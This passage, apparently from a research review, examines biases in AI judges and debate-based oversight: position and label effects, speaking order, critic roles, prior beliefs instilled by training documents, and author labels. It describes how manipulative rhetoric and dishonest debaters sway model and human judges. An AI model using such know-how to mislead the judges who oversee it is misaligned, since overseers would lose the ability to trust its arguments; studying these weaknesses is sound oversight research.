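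The theory therefore allows a lean towards either answer, so it is compatible with the mixed experimental results but of little use for predicting them. It also fits the summary experiment poorly. In both layouts, the slot next to the article was the middle one of the three texts, where a U-shaped pattern would give a summary the least influence. More influence also doesn't necessarily mean more approval, because a judge that gives more weight to the first answer should also give more weight to its mistakes.

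*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) provides better evidence that the bias operates through attention in real judges. The study altered the internal workings of 41 open models while they were judging. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, components that each draw information from some tokens more than others. Switching off a few selected heads reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for heads chosen at random. This shows that the bias depends partly on particular heads, but not why those heads produce it. The cause could be causal attention, patterns learned from training data, or both.

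*Will the Judge Flip?* could predict which verdicts a swap would reverse by applying simple classifiers to the internal activity of four judge models just before they answered. Classifiers trained on JudgeBench also worked on MT-Bench. The paper does not show that the judges used the information the classifiers detected.

### How labels could tip the verdict

A judge usually gives its choice as a label such as "A" or "B", and it may favor one letter regardless of what the answers contain. Because the first answer is usually labeled "A", a preference for that letter looks the same as a preference for the first position.

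Suppose a judge starts with odds of 2 to 1 in favour of writing "A", and the content multiplies the odds by 1.5 in favour of the better answer. If the better answer is labelled "A", the odds for "A" become 3 to 1. If it is labelled "B", they are still 2 to 1.5, so the judge writes "A" both times, and swapping the answers flips the verdict. If the content is clear enough to multiply the odds by 5, the judge picks the better answer in either order. A fixed inclination can therefore decide close comparisons without changing clear ones. The same arithmetic applies if the judge favours a slot rather than a label, so a higher flip rate among close pairs doesn't distinguish between the two.

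To separate them, researchers have to move the labels and the text independently. In *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) asked Llama 2, an open model from Meta, to classify film reviews as "(A) Negative" or "(B) Positive". It was right about every positive review but only 15% of the negative ones. The model might have preferred positive answers, so they changed the options to "(A) Positive" and "(B) Negative", and it then favoured "Negative", which was now B. That could have been a preference for the last option, so they listed B above A, but the model still favoured B. When they replaced the letters with P and N, it classified 75% of the positive reviews and 96% of the negative ones correctly.

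*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) reached a similar conclusion about the models of its time on multiple-choice tests. The bias came mainly from preferences for particular label tokens. The effect of position was less regular and varied with the model and task.

Labels don't explain all of the bias. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants, Claude-v1's bias changed sharply, but GPT-4 still favoured the first answer, and its consistency only rose from 65.0% to 66.2%. More recently, Villuri and colleagues tried three sets of labels with Qwen3-8B on JudgeBench. When the answers were swapped, the model's verdict flipped on 51% of pairs labelled X and Y, 70% of those labelled A and B, and 78% of those labelled 1 and 2. Each set named the same two slots, so the labels clearly affected the strength of the bias. But the first slot always had the first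 label of its set, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the remaining bias came from position alone.

### Why the results may not carry over to debates

In these experiments, each model wrote its answer or summary without seeing the other's, so the pair makes equal sense in either order. In a debate, the closing speech usually responds to the opening one. If a researcher swaps the two finished speeches, the judge reads a rebuttal before the argument it rebuts, and a change of verdict might reflect confusion as much as position bias. If the debaters write new speeches for the new order, the content changes along with the order.

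A reply could also weaken or reverse the order bias that a judge shows with separate answers. A judge that favours the first text may change its mind when the second points out an error in it, but independent summaries don't point out each other's errors. A rebuttal could also give the last speaker an advantage that wouldn't appear when a judge compares finished answers. A 45% flip rate on edited stories therefore doesn't predict how often speaking order will decide a debate, or which speaker it will favour.

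## Debates judged by models: speaking order, side labels and assigned roles

In 2024, Liu, Liu and He ran one of the first tests of how judge models treat speeches that answer each other. They used debates from debate.org, a website where one user argued for a proposition (Pro), another argued against it (Con), and other users voted on whose arguments were more convincing. They selected debates with three to five rounds and a winning margin of more than two votes.

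In the balanced sample of 1,300 debates, a judge that always agreed with the audience would pick the closing side exactly half the time.

GPT-3.5 picked the closing side more often than that. With Pro labelled A and Con labelled B, it picked Pro in 389 of the 642 debates that Pro closed and Con in 427 of the 642 that Con closed. The closing side therefore won 816 of 1,284 verdicts, or 63.6%. The table gives Pro's share of the verdicts with three pairs of labels.

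| Labels for Pro and Con | Pro's share when Pro closed | Pro's share when Con closed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60.6% | 33.5% |
| P and C | 62.5% | 28.6% |
| 1 and -1 | 36.8% | 10.9% |

With each pair of labels, Pro's share of the verdicts was 26 to 34 percentage points higher when it spoke last. The labels also affected the verdicts. When Con was labeled -1, it won most of them even in debates where Pro spoke last.

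The final instruction in these runs always named Pro first, which also helped Con. Using the labels A and B, the team compared this fixed order with a random one. Always naming Pro first moved 86 of GPT-3.5's verdicts from Pro to Con and 25 from Con to Pro.

Liu, Liu and He next swapped the two sides' labels while randomising the order in which the instruction named them. Swapping A and B changed 237 of GPT-3.5's verdicts, and in 178 of those the side labelled B won both times. Swapping 1 and -1 changed 589 verdicts, about 45% of the sample, and in 556 of those the side labelled -1 won both times. M and N produced very little bias. They are also neighbours in the alphabet but rarely stand for first and second, so the researchers suspect that the preference between A and B comes from how people usually use those letters.

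GPT-4 had the same three biases, though its bias toward the side that spoke last was much weaker. With the labels A and B, Pro won 55.2% of the verdicts when it spoke last and 45.1% when Con did. Swapping A and B changed only 40 verdicts, but swapping the words "Pro" and "Con" changed 587. The speeches reveal which side each user is on, so swapping the words made the labels contradict the text, which may have confused the model. GPT-4 must also have been biased toward the word "Con", because it answered "Con" both times in 581 of those debates and "Pro" both times in only six. If it had just ignored the new labels and named the stance it judged the winner, it would often have answered "Pro" both times.

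### Did the models learn the closing bias from people?

In 6,058 debates from the site, without any balancing, the rule "the closing side wins" matched 67.5% of the audience's decisions. Con closed about 78% of the debates and won more often than Pro, but that doesn't fully explain the rule's success, because picking Con every time would have matched only 55% to 63% of decisions, depending on the number of rounds.

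The audience may have been biased towards the last speaker. The last speaker may also have argued better, because they could answer their opponent and the opponent could not reply, as in the last-mover result for feature debates. In either case, a model trained on human writing could learn to expect the closing side to win. This expectation is useful for judging the original debates and leads to errors only when an experimenter balances the sample.

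The audience's bias also affects the accuracy scores, because the audience's vote is the answer key and a judge that shares its bias scores higher. On the unbalanced debates, GPT-3.5 agreed with the audience 82.0% of the time and GPT-4 86.2%, while two of the researchers, who judged 75 debates themselves, agreed with it 77% and 79% of the time.

After the team balanced which side spoke last and randomised the labels and the order of the options, GPT-3.5 still favoured Pro and GPT-4 favoured Con. GPT-3.5's preference may have come from its tendency to agree with whatever proposition it was given. In a small trial, asking GPT-3.5 to explain its evaluation before naming a winner moved its verdicts towards Pro. Con was always the second option in that trial, so explaining first seemed to reduce position bias, but it may only have added a bias in the opposite direction.

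### Why a sequential debate has no clean swap

Liu, Liu and He compared debates in which Pro spoke last with different debates in which Con spoke last. A swap test would instead reverse the order of the speeches within one debate, but if the speakers take turns, this puts a rebuttal before the argument it answers.

In the deleted folder example, the critic reveals in the closing speech that the folder held the only copy of last year's invoices. If the judge reads that speech first, the defender seems to ignore the missing invoices. A judge that marks the defender down for this isn't necessarily biased towards either position.

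Khan and colleagues avoided the problem by having both debaters write at the same time. In each round, a debater could answer anything from earlier rounds but could not see its opponent's new speech. Swapping the two speeches within every round therefore keeps each reply after the argument it answers, so any change in the verdict comes from the arrangement or from noise.

The bias was largest in GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weakest judge in this comparison. When swapping the answers reversed GPT-4-Turbo's verdict, the team expected its confidence to be close to 50%. Its confidence was lower on average in those cases, but it stayed above 98% in a quarter of them. Discarding low-confidence verdicts would therefore miss many that depended on position.

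Simultaneous turns make a clean swap possible because neither debater gets the last word. Kenton and colleagues tested whether the last word matters by running debates in both simultaneous and sequential formats. In the sequential format, Bob saw Alice's speech before writing his own, and Alice could not answer his final one. Judges were about equally accurate in both formats, and the researchers concluded that the asymmetry was unimportant.

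That conclusion is too strong, because average accuracy can hide a bias here too. Bob defends the right answer half the time, so any extra debates he wins by speaking last would add about as many right verdicts as wrong ones. A better test would compare how often Bob wins in each format.

Khan and colleagues checked for position bias by reordering finished debates, while Kenton and colleagues generated new debates for the reversed order. Generating new debates lets the debaters adapt to their positions, so it is better suited to estimating how accurate a whole debate system will be, but it can't isolate the effect of position. Kenton and colleagues found that judges favoured one position more in debates than in the other formats they tested. Judging both orders hardly changed average accuracy, so they concluded that randomising the positions is enough, which avoids a second judgement.

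### Order tests since 2025

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found a strong advantage for the second speaker. They had four models debate 145 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, with three turns per debater and Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. In five of the six pairings of debaters, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the 290 sequential debates. The exception paired the strongest debater, OpenAI's o3, with the weakest, Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the difference in skill may have outweighed the effect of speaking order.

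The choice of sides may explain part of this result. Before each sequential debate, one model read a description of the judge and then chose which side to defend. The researchers had written the description so that the judge's views conflicted with the model's own. The models often chose the side that the described judge would favor over the side that matched their own view. But the real judge's instructions included no such views and told it to be objective.

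If the model that chose its side also spoke first, as the design suggests, first speakers often argued against their own beliefs and left their opponents to defend those beliefs. Models from different companies probably share many moral opinions, so second speakers may often have had the side that both debaters and the judge already favoured. Carro and colleagues also found that models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed.

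The judge's consistency is another reason to suspect this. In the sequential debates on a given question, it chose the same side 85.9% of the time on average, regardless of which model defended it. Suppose a judge backs one side in 86 of 100 debates, and that side speaks second in half of the 100. The second speaker could win at most those 50 debates plus the 14 in which the judge backed the other side, or 64% of the verdicts. A larger share would mean that the judge's preferred side had spoken second more often than first.

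Speaking last isn't always an advantage. *When Order Matters* reports a first-speaker influence, and human judges in the detective-story debates of Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues were more accurate when the side with the true answer spoke first (63% against 41%).

#### Legal arguments that can trade places

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, by Oisin Suttle and David Lillis, tests order more cleanly. It uses 15 appeal cases from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which at least one judge dissented. Models wrote arguments for each party, and the researchers put these in a bank so they could combine them in different ways. Other models then read the facts with an argument from each side and decided the case. Unlike speeches in a sequential debate, the arguments in the bank didn't depend on one another, so the researchers could swap the parties'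 order without making the text incoherent.

Reversing the order of the parties changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge model. Eight of the models had a statistically significant preference for one position. However, the cases had divided experienced human judges, so neither answer was clearly right and a small preference could easily decide the result.

#### News items with a known answer

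Han, Zheng and Tang (2025), in *Debate-to-Detect*, found much smaller effects in a system for spotting false news, where copies of GPT-4o argue that a news item is real (the "Affirmative" side) or fake (the "Negative" side). After the closing statements, one judge writes a neutral summary. Five more judges then score the debate on factuality, source reliability, reasoning, clarity and ethics. Each divides seven points between the sides, so the total is 35 and a tie is impossible.

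The team reversed which side spoke first on 100 real and 100 fake items, and the verdict changed on 12 of the 200. In a second test, they kept the order but renamed the sides "Supporter" and "Skeptic", and the verdict changed on nine.

The real effects may be even smaller than these numbers. The debaters wrote with a temperature of 0.7, so their wording varied from run to run, and changing the speaking order also meant generating new arguments. Han and colleagues don't report how often the verdict changes when the system is rerun with the same order and labels, so some or all of the 12 changes could be ordinary variation.

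The relabelling test is also limited because it replaced one pair of meaningful names with another, and "Skeptic" is hardly neutral. To find out whether the name "Affirmative" helps a side, the team would have had to give it to the side arguing that the item was fake, but the name would then have contradicted the speeches, as "Pro" and "Con" did when they were swapped.

All 21 changed verdicts came from close debates. In each one, the score moved by no more than five points, so the original winner had at most 22 of the 35 points. This fits the two studies' results, since order had little effect on news items that the system could usually classify and much more on legal cases chosen because experts disagreed. But Suttle and Lillis swapped arguments while Han and colleagues reran whole debates, so difficulty may not be the only reason the results differ.

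### Does the judge check what the critic says?

In the debates described so far, both speakers had the same task of winning. Some newer protocols give them different roles. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a proposer solves a problem and defends its solution, while a critic examines the solution and is free to agree or disagree. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. Because the critic doesn't have to object, its disagreement is evidence that something is wrong, if the critic is good at spotting errors.

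The study used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which a model must work out the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. Its baseline was a form of consultancy in which the proposer chose its own answer and defended it without a critic. The researchers measured judging with macro-F1, which weights performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

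They also reviewed the judges' written reasoning. For each correct verdict, they recorded whether the judge had checked anything independently or had only summarised what the speakers said. The table gives the share of correct verdicts with independent checking.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points of macro-F1 | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
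| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | -0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. The gain depended partly on the prompt, and fell to 7.3 points for the first pairing when the judge had simpler instructions.

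In the last two pairings, the judge checked less when a critic was present. The researchers say that these judges summarised the criticism as testimony and that the others treated it as a claim to verify.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) gives an example of each. One programming task was to build a tree of n connected nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number, s. The smallest possible sum is 2n - 1, but the proposer's program rejected only sums smaller than n. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample cases and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out that three nodes can't have a sum of 3, because the minimum is 5, the judge derived the minimum itself, traced the program on that case and rejected it.

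In the other example, a program worked for every input except zero, and the critic pointed this out. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, produced a table of checks that included the zero case, but the table listed a special rule for zero that the program did not have. The judge confidently dismissed the objection and accepted the faulty program. Because reasoning that looks like verification can be wrong, counting how often a judge appears to check is a poor way to tell whether its checks are sound.

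Checking may not be what made debate work. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, so a judge that trusted the critic completely would have gained nothing. In the three successful pairings, the judge scored within three points of the critic, as it would have if it had simply adopted the critic's opinion. Because the critic's skill and the judge's checking varied together, these five pairings can't show how much each contributed.

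#### What the rebuttals added

The researchers also removed every speech after the critic's first message. In the successful pairings, judges' verdicts stayed the same 94% to 99% of the time, and their scores did not differ significantly. The whole gain therefore came from the critic's first message.

In the short version, the proposer never responds to the critic. Letting the proposer reply changed at most 6% of verdicts, which limits how much an unanswered criticism could have misled these judges. Khan and colleagues had also found that extra rounds did not make their model judges more accurate, and that weaker judges became less accurate after the second round.

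However, the experiment doesn't separate the critic's message from its role. The judge always knew which speaker was the critic and always read the solution before the criticism. To measure the effect of the role alone, researchers could attach the same objection to a speaker called "critic", "reviewer" or "second proposer" and see whether the label changes how often the judge checks it. They could also have the proposer itself admit the flaw. An admission against its own interest might deserve more weight, so a changed verdict then wouldn't necessarily show bias.

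### When the judge already agrees with one side

A judge's own opinion can affect all of these experiments. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how persuasive short statements were, from 1 to 7. A model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6. Neither sentence contains an argument, and human raters gave both a 1.

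The team then tested debates in which the two speeches had the same structure but defended opposite sides of a claim. Seven models scored them, and the side with the true claim got higher scores. On claims involving harmful stereotypes, the difference was 2.22 points for Gemma-2-9B, 2.05 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for OLMo-3-7B. The preference remained when the speeches swapped order, so order didn't cause it. Asking OLMo-3-7B to reason explicitly before scoring raised its difference from 0.36 to 2.86.

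Whether a judge is wrong to prefer the truth depends on its task. Liu, Liu and He asked who had won a debate, which was supposed to depend on the quality of the arguments. When debate is used for oversight, the judge has to find the right answer, so it would be strange to forbid it from using what it knows. But oversight is most needed when the debaters know more than the judge, which is also when the judge's opinion is least reliable.

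To show that the models were responding to belief rather than truth, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Dr Soriel Anvik, and trained a copy of OLMo-3-7B on 1,002 documents praising him. Its score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, while its score for a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Another copy, trained on 836 critical documents, shifted in the opposite direction. Training on documents about a subject can therefore change how a model rates arguments about it, even when there are no facts about the subject.

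Such a preference can look like an order effect. Suppose a judge ignores the speeches and always picks the side it already favors. If that side happens to close 70 of 100 debates, the closing side wins 70% of the time, even though speaking order has no effect on the judge's verdicts. Balancing the sample by the audience's verdict, as Liu, Liu and He did, doesn't rule this out, because the judge's opinions may differ from the audience's. Researchers can ask the judge for its answer before it reads the debate, then make sure its preferred side opens and closes equally often.

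A strong opinion can also hide an order effect, because a judge that always sticks to its opinion gives the same verdict in both orders and has a flip rate of zero. GPT-4o's steady verdicts on news items could partly reflect what it already believed about them. Carro and colleagues suspected that prior beliefs played a substantial part in Claude 3.5 Haiku's consistency on moral dilemmas.

A low flip rate is therefore reassuring only if the judge also responds to better arguments. Suttle and Lillis tested this by keeping the case the same and changing which model argued for each party. They wanted a judge that a good argument could persuade but that didn't simply side with the more skilful advocate. Because their cases have no agreed answer, a changed verdict shows that the advocate made a difference, but not whether the change was correct.

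## Debates judged by people

Order effects in AI judges are a reason to prefer human judges only if order affects people less. Irving and colleagues also designed debate with human judges in mind, so people's errors affect how well the method works.

### Long debates that the judge can question

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran debates in which people played every part. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters could read a science fiction story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, could ask the debaters questions, and chose whether to continue. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Before that penalty,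 a final probability of 50% on the right answer scored -1, and 90% scored -0.15.

With human debaters, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and debates took fewer rounds (2.7 on average, compared with 4.0 for consultancies). When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, human judges did about equally well in both formats, although Khan and colleagues later found that judges did better with debate when the debaters were models.

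One debate was about why a Soviet spy had sold small arms to some Cubans. After the first round, the judge gave the right answer a probability of only 30%, complaining that the debater defending it hadn't mentioned the arms. After the second round, the judge admitted misreading the speech and raised the probability to 60%. It reached 99% when the debater quoted a passage in which the spy planted evidence against the Cubans.

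In a quarter of the mistaken debate verdicts, the judge ended the debate after one round. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and ended the debate at once, so nobody could answer the argument that had changed the judge's mind. The latest speech can get too much weight this way, but this accounts for only about two of the two dozen mistakes. Honest debaters often contributed to the mistakes too, and failed to use important evidence in 46% of them.

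After pilot debates, Michael and colleagues had both debaters write their opening statements at the same time, so that the first speaker couldn't frame the dispute and a dishonest second speaker couldn't build a story around the honest one's opening. But in later rounds Debater A always spoke before Debater B, so B had the last word whenever the judge stopped. The paper's results don't compare how often A and B won, and average accuracy can't show whether speaking last helped B.

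### Four detective stories and four kinds of rhetoric

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues at Brown University ran a more tightly controlled experiment in 2026. They used four short mysteries with known solutions, about a missing quarterback, a diamond necklace, a briefcase stolen on a train and a school trophy. In each debate, one model accused the true culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each side gave three speeches: an account of the facts, an accusation and a rebuttal.

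The 369 participants, recruited online, each read one debate without seeing the original story, then chose the side they thought was accusing the real culprit. Those who chose correctly earned an extra $0.50.

Each of the four stories had one plain debate. The team also rewrote the accusation and rebuttal of one side at a time, in four ways with two versions of each, for a total of 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates.

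| Manipulation | What the rewritten side does | Shift towards that side, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Keeps returning to one early fact as the standard for judging later evidence | 9.2 |
| Fallacies | Relies on a faulty form of reasoning, such as misstating the opponent's claim | 7.1 |
| Jargon | Restates ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms | 7.2 |
| Verbosity | Adds a second reason, with its own facts | 11.1 |

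People chose Side A 66.9% of the time when the manipulation was on Side A and 49.7% when it was on Side B. The average shift towards the manipulated side is half of that difference, or 8.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). No single manipulation had a statistically significant effect, and the four effects didn't differ detectably from one another. Differences between the stories can't explain the pooled result, because both sides of every story received the same set of manipulations.

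The size of the shift is less certain. The team kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six judge models towards the manipulated side and moved none away, so people read only rhetoric that had already worked on models. Jargon-filled speeches that weren't selected this way might sway people less. The verbose speeches also contained more evidence, so it could be reasonable to find them more convincing.

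Of the 72 people who read the plain debates, 70.8% chose Side A. Compared with that baseline, adding manipulative rhetoric to Side A's case didn't raise its share, while adding it to Side B's cut Side A's share by about 21 points. With so few readers, this difference may be due to chance, or the rhetoric may have helped mainly the side that spoke second.

People were poor at noticing the manipulation. About 55% reported biased argument in the manipulated debates, compared with 49% in the plain ones. The 88 people who correctly named the manipulated side chose it less often than the others (48% against 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit. Experience judging debates didn't help either, and people who reported high confidence were right less than half the time.

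The task was very hard in this form. Across all the debates, people were right barely more often than chance, so almost any cue could have swayed them.

### Was it the order or the stories?

Side A always spoke first. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The difference was much larger in the plain debates, where the figures were 75% and 32%, than in the manipulated debates, where they work out to about 60% and 43%.

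The apparent strong preference for the first speaker could instead reflect differences between the stories, because speaking order never varied within a story. The culprit's accuser spoke first in every version of the quarterback and necklace debates and second in every version of the briefcase and trophy debates. If the innocent rival had a better case in the second pair of stories, the same figures would appear without any order effect.

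Balancing the order ensures that speaking first is no clue to who is right. The paper's appendix says it also allows an estimate of the order's effect without confounding, but each story was judged in only one order, so the results don't show how people would have judged the same story in the other. The order analysis doesn't control for story, and adding that control wouldn't help, for the same reason.

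The reported significance level, p < .001, is misleading for the same reason. The calculation counts 369 people as independent evidence, but speaking order varied only between stories, and there were only four. If the team had assigned the orders at random and order made no difference, there would still be a one-in-six chance that the culprit's accuser spoke first in both of the stories people judged most accurately.

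People chose the manipulated side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. These figures come from counting the same choices of Side A and Side B in a different way, so they have the same problem and don't separately confirm the effect.

Other data from the study give some idea of whether the second pair of stories was harder. The stories came from a mystery website, whose readers had voted on the suspects after reading the full text. The table shows the culprit's share of the guilty votes that went to either the culprit or the rival. Accuracy by story is available only for the 242 participants whose written explanations the team analysed.

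| Story | Culprit's accuser speaks | Culprit's share of website votes | Participants who were right | Models right on the plain debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterback | First | 84% | 72% | 3 of 6 |
| Necklace | First | 53% | 66% | 2 of 6 |
| Briefcase | Second | 58% | 29% | 3 of 6 |
| Trophy | Second | 86% | 51% | 5 of 6 |

Each pair contains one story that the website's readers found fairly easy and one that divided them, so the full stories seem about equally hard across the pairs. The six models that screened the debates did slightly better on the second pair. Both comparisons make an order effect more plausible.

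But neither measures how hard the debates were for people, and the debates differed in content. In the necklace story, the thief's high heels could have left marks in the bedroom carpet. Of the 34 people who based their explanation mainly on physical evidence, 29 were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who relied on something else. People cited physical evidence only three times in the briefcase and trophy debates combined. A useful physical clue could explain much of the accuracy on the necklace story, regardless of who spoke first.

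The result is best treated as a promising lead, which the team could check by running a swap test on the existing speeches. The rebuttals answer the accusations from the previous stage rather than each other, so the team could swap the two speeches within each stage, as Khan and colleagues did within each round.

### Do people and models lean in opposite directions?

The participants chose the first speaker in about 61% of all the debates, whereas GPT-3.5 favoured the closing side in the debate.org experiment. The human voters on debate.org also sided with the closing speaker more often than not, so people don't always favour the first speaker.

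The formats could explain much of the difference. On debate.org, the last speaker could respond to everything the opponent had written, whereas speaking last in the detective debates gave little strategic advantage because the last speaker couldn't respond to the other side's rebuttal.

Comparing people and models on the same debates removes this difference. Liu and colleagues planned this comparison when they registered the study but left it out of their analysis. They published the verdicts of the six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On the four plain debates, the models chose the first speaker in 9 of 24 verdicts, or 38%, compared with 71% for people. The models were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the speaker accusing the culprit went first and in 8 of 12 when that speaker went second.

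Across all 68 debates, the models' accuracy was 43% when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 63% when it spoke second, almost the reverse of the human figures. This larger sample is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the team used the same verdicts to decide which manipulated debates to keep.

People and models clearly responded differently to these texts, but speaking order may not be the reason. In the trophy debate, for example, models may have found the case against the culprit stronger than people did. On the plain debates, the models' preference for the second speaker is also small enough to be chance, since 24 coin tosses would split 9 to 15 or more unevenly about 31% of the time.

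*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared people and AI models as judges of debates on scientific questions. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions such as whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The debaters wrote at the same time because the team's earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, had found a bias towards the second speaker in sequential debates. The researchers also prepared every debate in both orders, so average accuracy measures how much debate helped rather than which speaker the judges favoured.

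The study had 507 human participants across five conditions. In the main debate condition, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading the debate to 57.6% afterwards. With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. Unlike in the detective experiment, more confident people were more often right. Across the conditions in which people read debates on the claim they were judging, accuracy was 61% overall and 74% among those at least 75% confident.

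Accuracy improved less consistently for judge models than for people. When not told to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the models started with much higher accuracy than people did, probably because their training data included the facts, and a debate can add little when the judge already has the answer. The figures therefore don't show that people are better judges.

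## Author and expert labels on identical text

In a debate between people or models, each speaker's name appears with that speaker's arguments, so it is hard to tell whether the name or the arguments influenced the judge. Some researchers avoid this problem by keeping a text fixed and changing only its claimed author or endorser.

### Human and AI authors

Judge models often prefer a text when it is labeled as human-written. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial story in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each passage. Thirteen models and 556 people chose which version better matched the style, with no labels, with the true authors' names, or with the names swapped. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's version.

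| Judges | True labels | No labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 47.8% | 55.3% | 61.5% |
| Models | 29.8% | 49.4% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3, so at least a third of the models' verdicts depended on the label. The effect was about as large when the labels read only "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", so Queneau's fame wasn't the reason. In a second experiment, 14 models judged passages that the same 14 models had written, and the labels shifted their choices by 25.8 points.

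The same kind of label made almost no difference in a much larger study of opinions. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, from lockdowns to Taiwan's sovereignty. The same models then rated how far they agreed with each statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. The conditions included no named source, "a person", a person from a particular country and an AI model.

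Attributing a statement to an AI model, compared with giving no label, lowered agreement by 0.85 percentage points for Mistral, 0.53 for Deepseek Reasoner and 0.34 for Grok 2. It raised o3-mini's agreement by 0.60 points, but attributing the statement to "a person" raised it by about as much.

The tasks may explain why the two results differ so much. Haverals and Martin's judges had to choose between two passages they found about equally good without labels, so a slight preference for human authors could decide many comparisons. Germani and Spitale's judges rated one statement at a time, and their average agreement was already above 90% when they saw no source.

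The judge's task also seems to matter. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked eight models how much they trusted answers to 150 health questions. Professionals had written one set of answers and GPT-4o the other, and each answer appeared under both a human and an AI label. All eight models trusted an answer more when it had the human label. Overall, however, they trusted GPT-4o's answers more than the professionals'.

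Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, instead had models and people rate how logical news comments were. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as a false dilemma. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave similar ratings under every label, with no significant difference between any two. The labels influenced the 505 human participants more. On a five-point scale, they rated the fallacious comments about 3.4 when the label named a human author, with or without AI help, but between 2.4 and 2.6 when it named an AI author or there was no label.

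Both experiments used GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the task probably accounts for much of the difference. Someone who can't check a health answer has a reason to care who wrote it, but whether an argument is a false dilemma doesn't depend on its author.

### Nationality and expected opinions

Germani and Spitale found much larger effects when the label gave the author's nationality. All four models agreed less with statements attributed to "a person from China". Deepseek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest drop, 6.18 points compared with no label. On Taiwan and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, its agreement fell by 24.43 points and Grok 2's by 14.22. The drop was 2.64 points for o3-mini and 4.51 for Mistral, although Mistral's was not statistically significant.

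Naming the author's nationality reduced some individual ratings to 0%. Deepseek Reasoner gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% agreement when it came from "a person", but 0% when it came from "a person from China". Its reasoning was that a Chinese author should be expected to support the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2's agreement with a statement supporting universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author was American.

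Germani and Spitale therefore doubt that simple hostility to China explains the results. They suggest that the models predict what someone from a given country would think, then rate a statement lower if it doesn't fit. On Gaza, Deepseek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese authors (1.17 points) and slightly less with those attributed to Americans (1.47 points).

This is nearly the opposite of Loi's view that a source may deserve more credence when it departs from its expected position. A judge might reasonably doubt that the author label is accurate, but that doubt is no reason to reject the statement. The explanation is tentative because it relies on a few striking examples and on the models' own accounts of their ratings.

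### A model's own work and the words "your own"

Judge models sometimes rate their own writing above other models' writing, which researchers call self-preference. The judge might recognise its own style, favour qualities common in its own writing, or see a label naming the author. Its writing might also be better than the other models' writing.

*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) tested how author labels affected votes on 30 blog posts by ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Claude voted for its own posts 60% of the time when the labels were true, but only 18.5% when its posts carried Gemini's name. However, the other two judges also favoured the name "Claude", so the name's reputation may have mattered more than which model was judging. The false labels also renamed all three posts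 at once, so a post could lose votes because another post had been given a more popular name.

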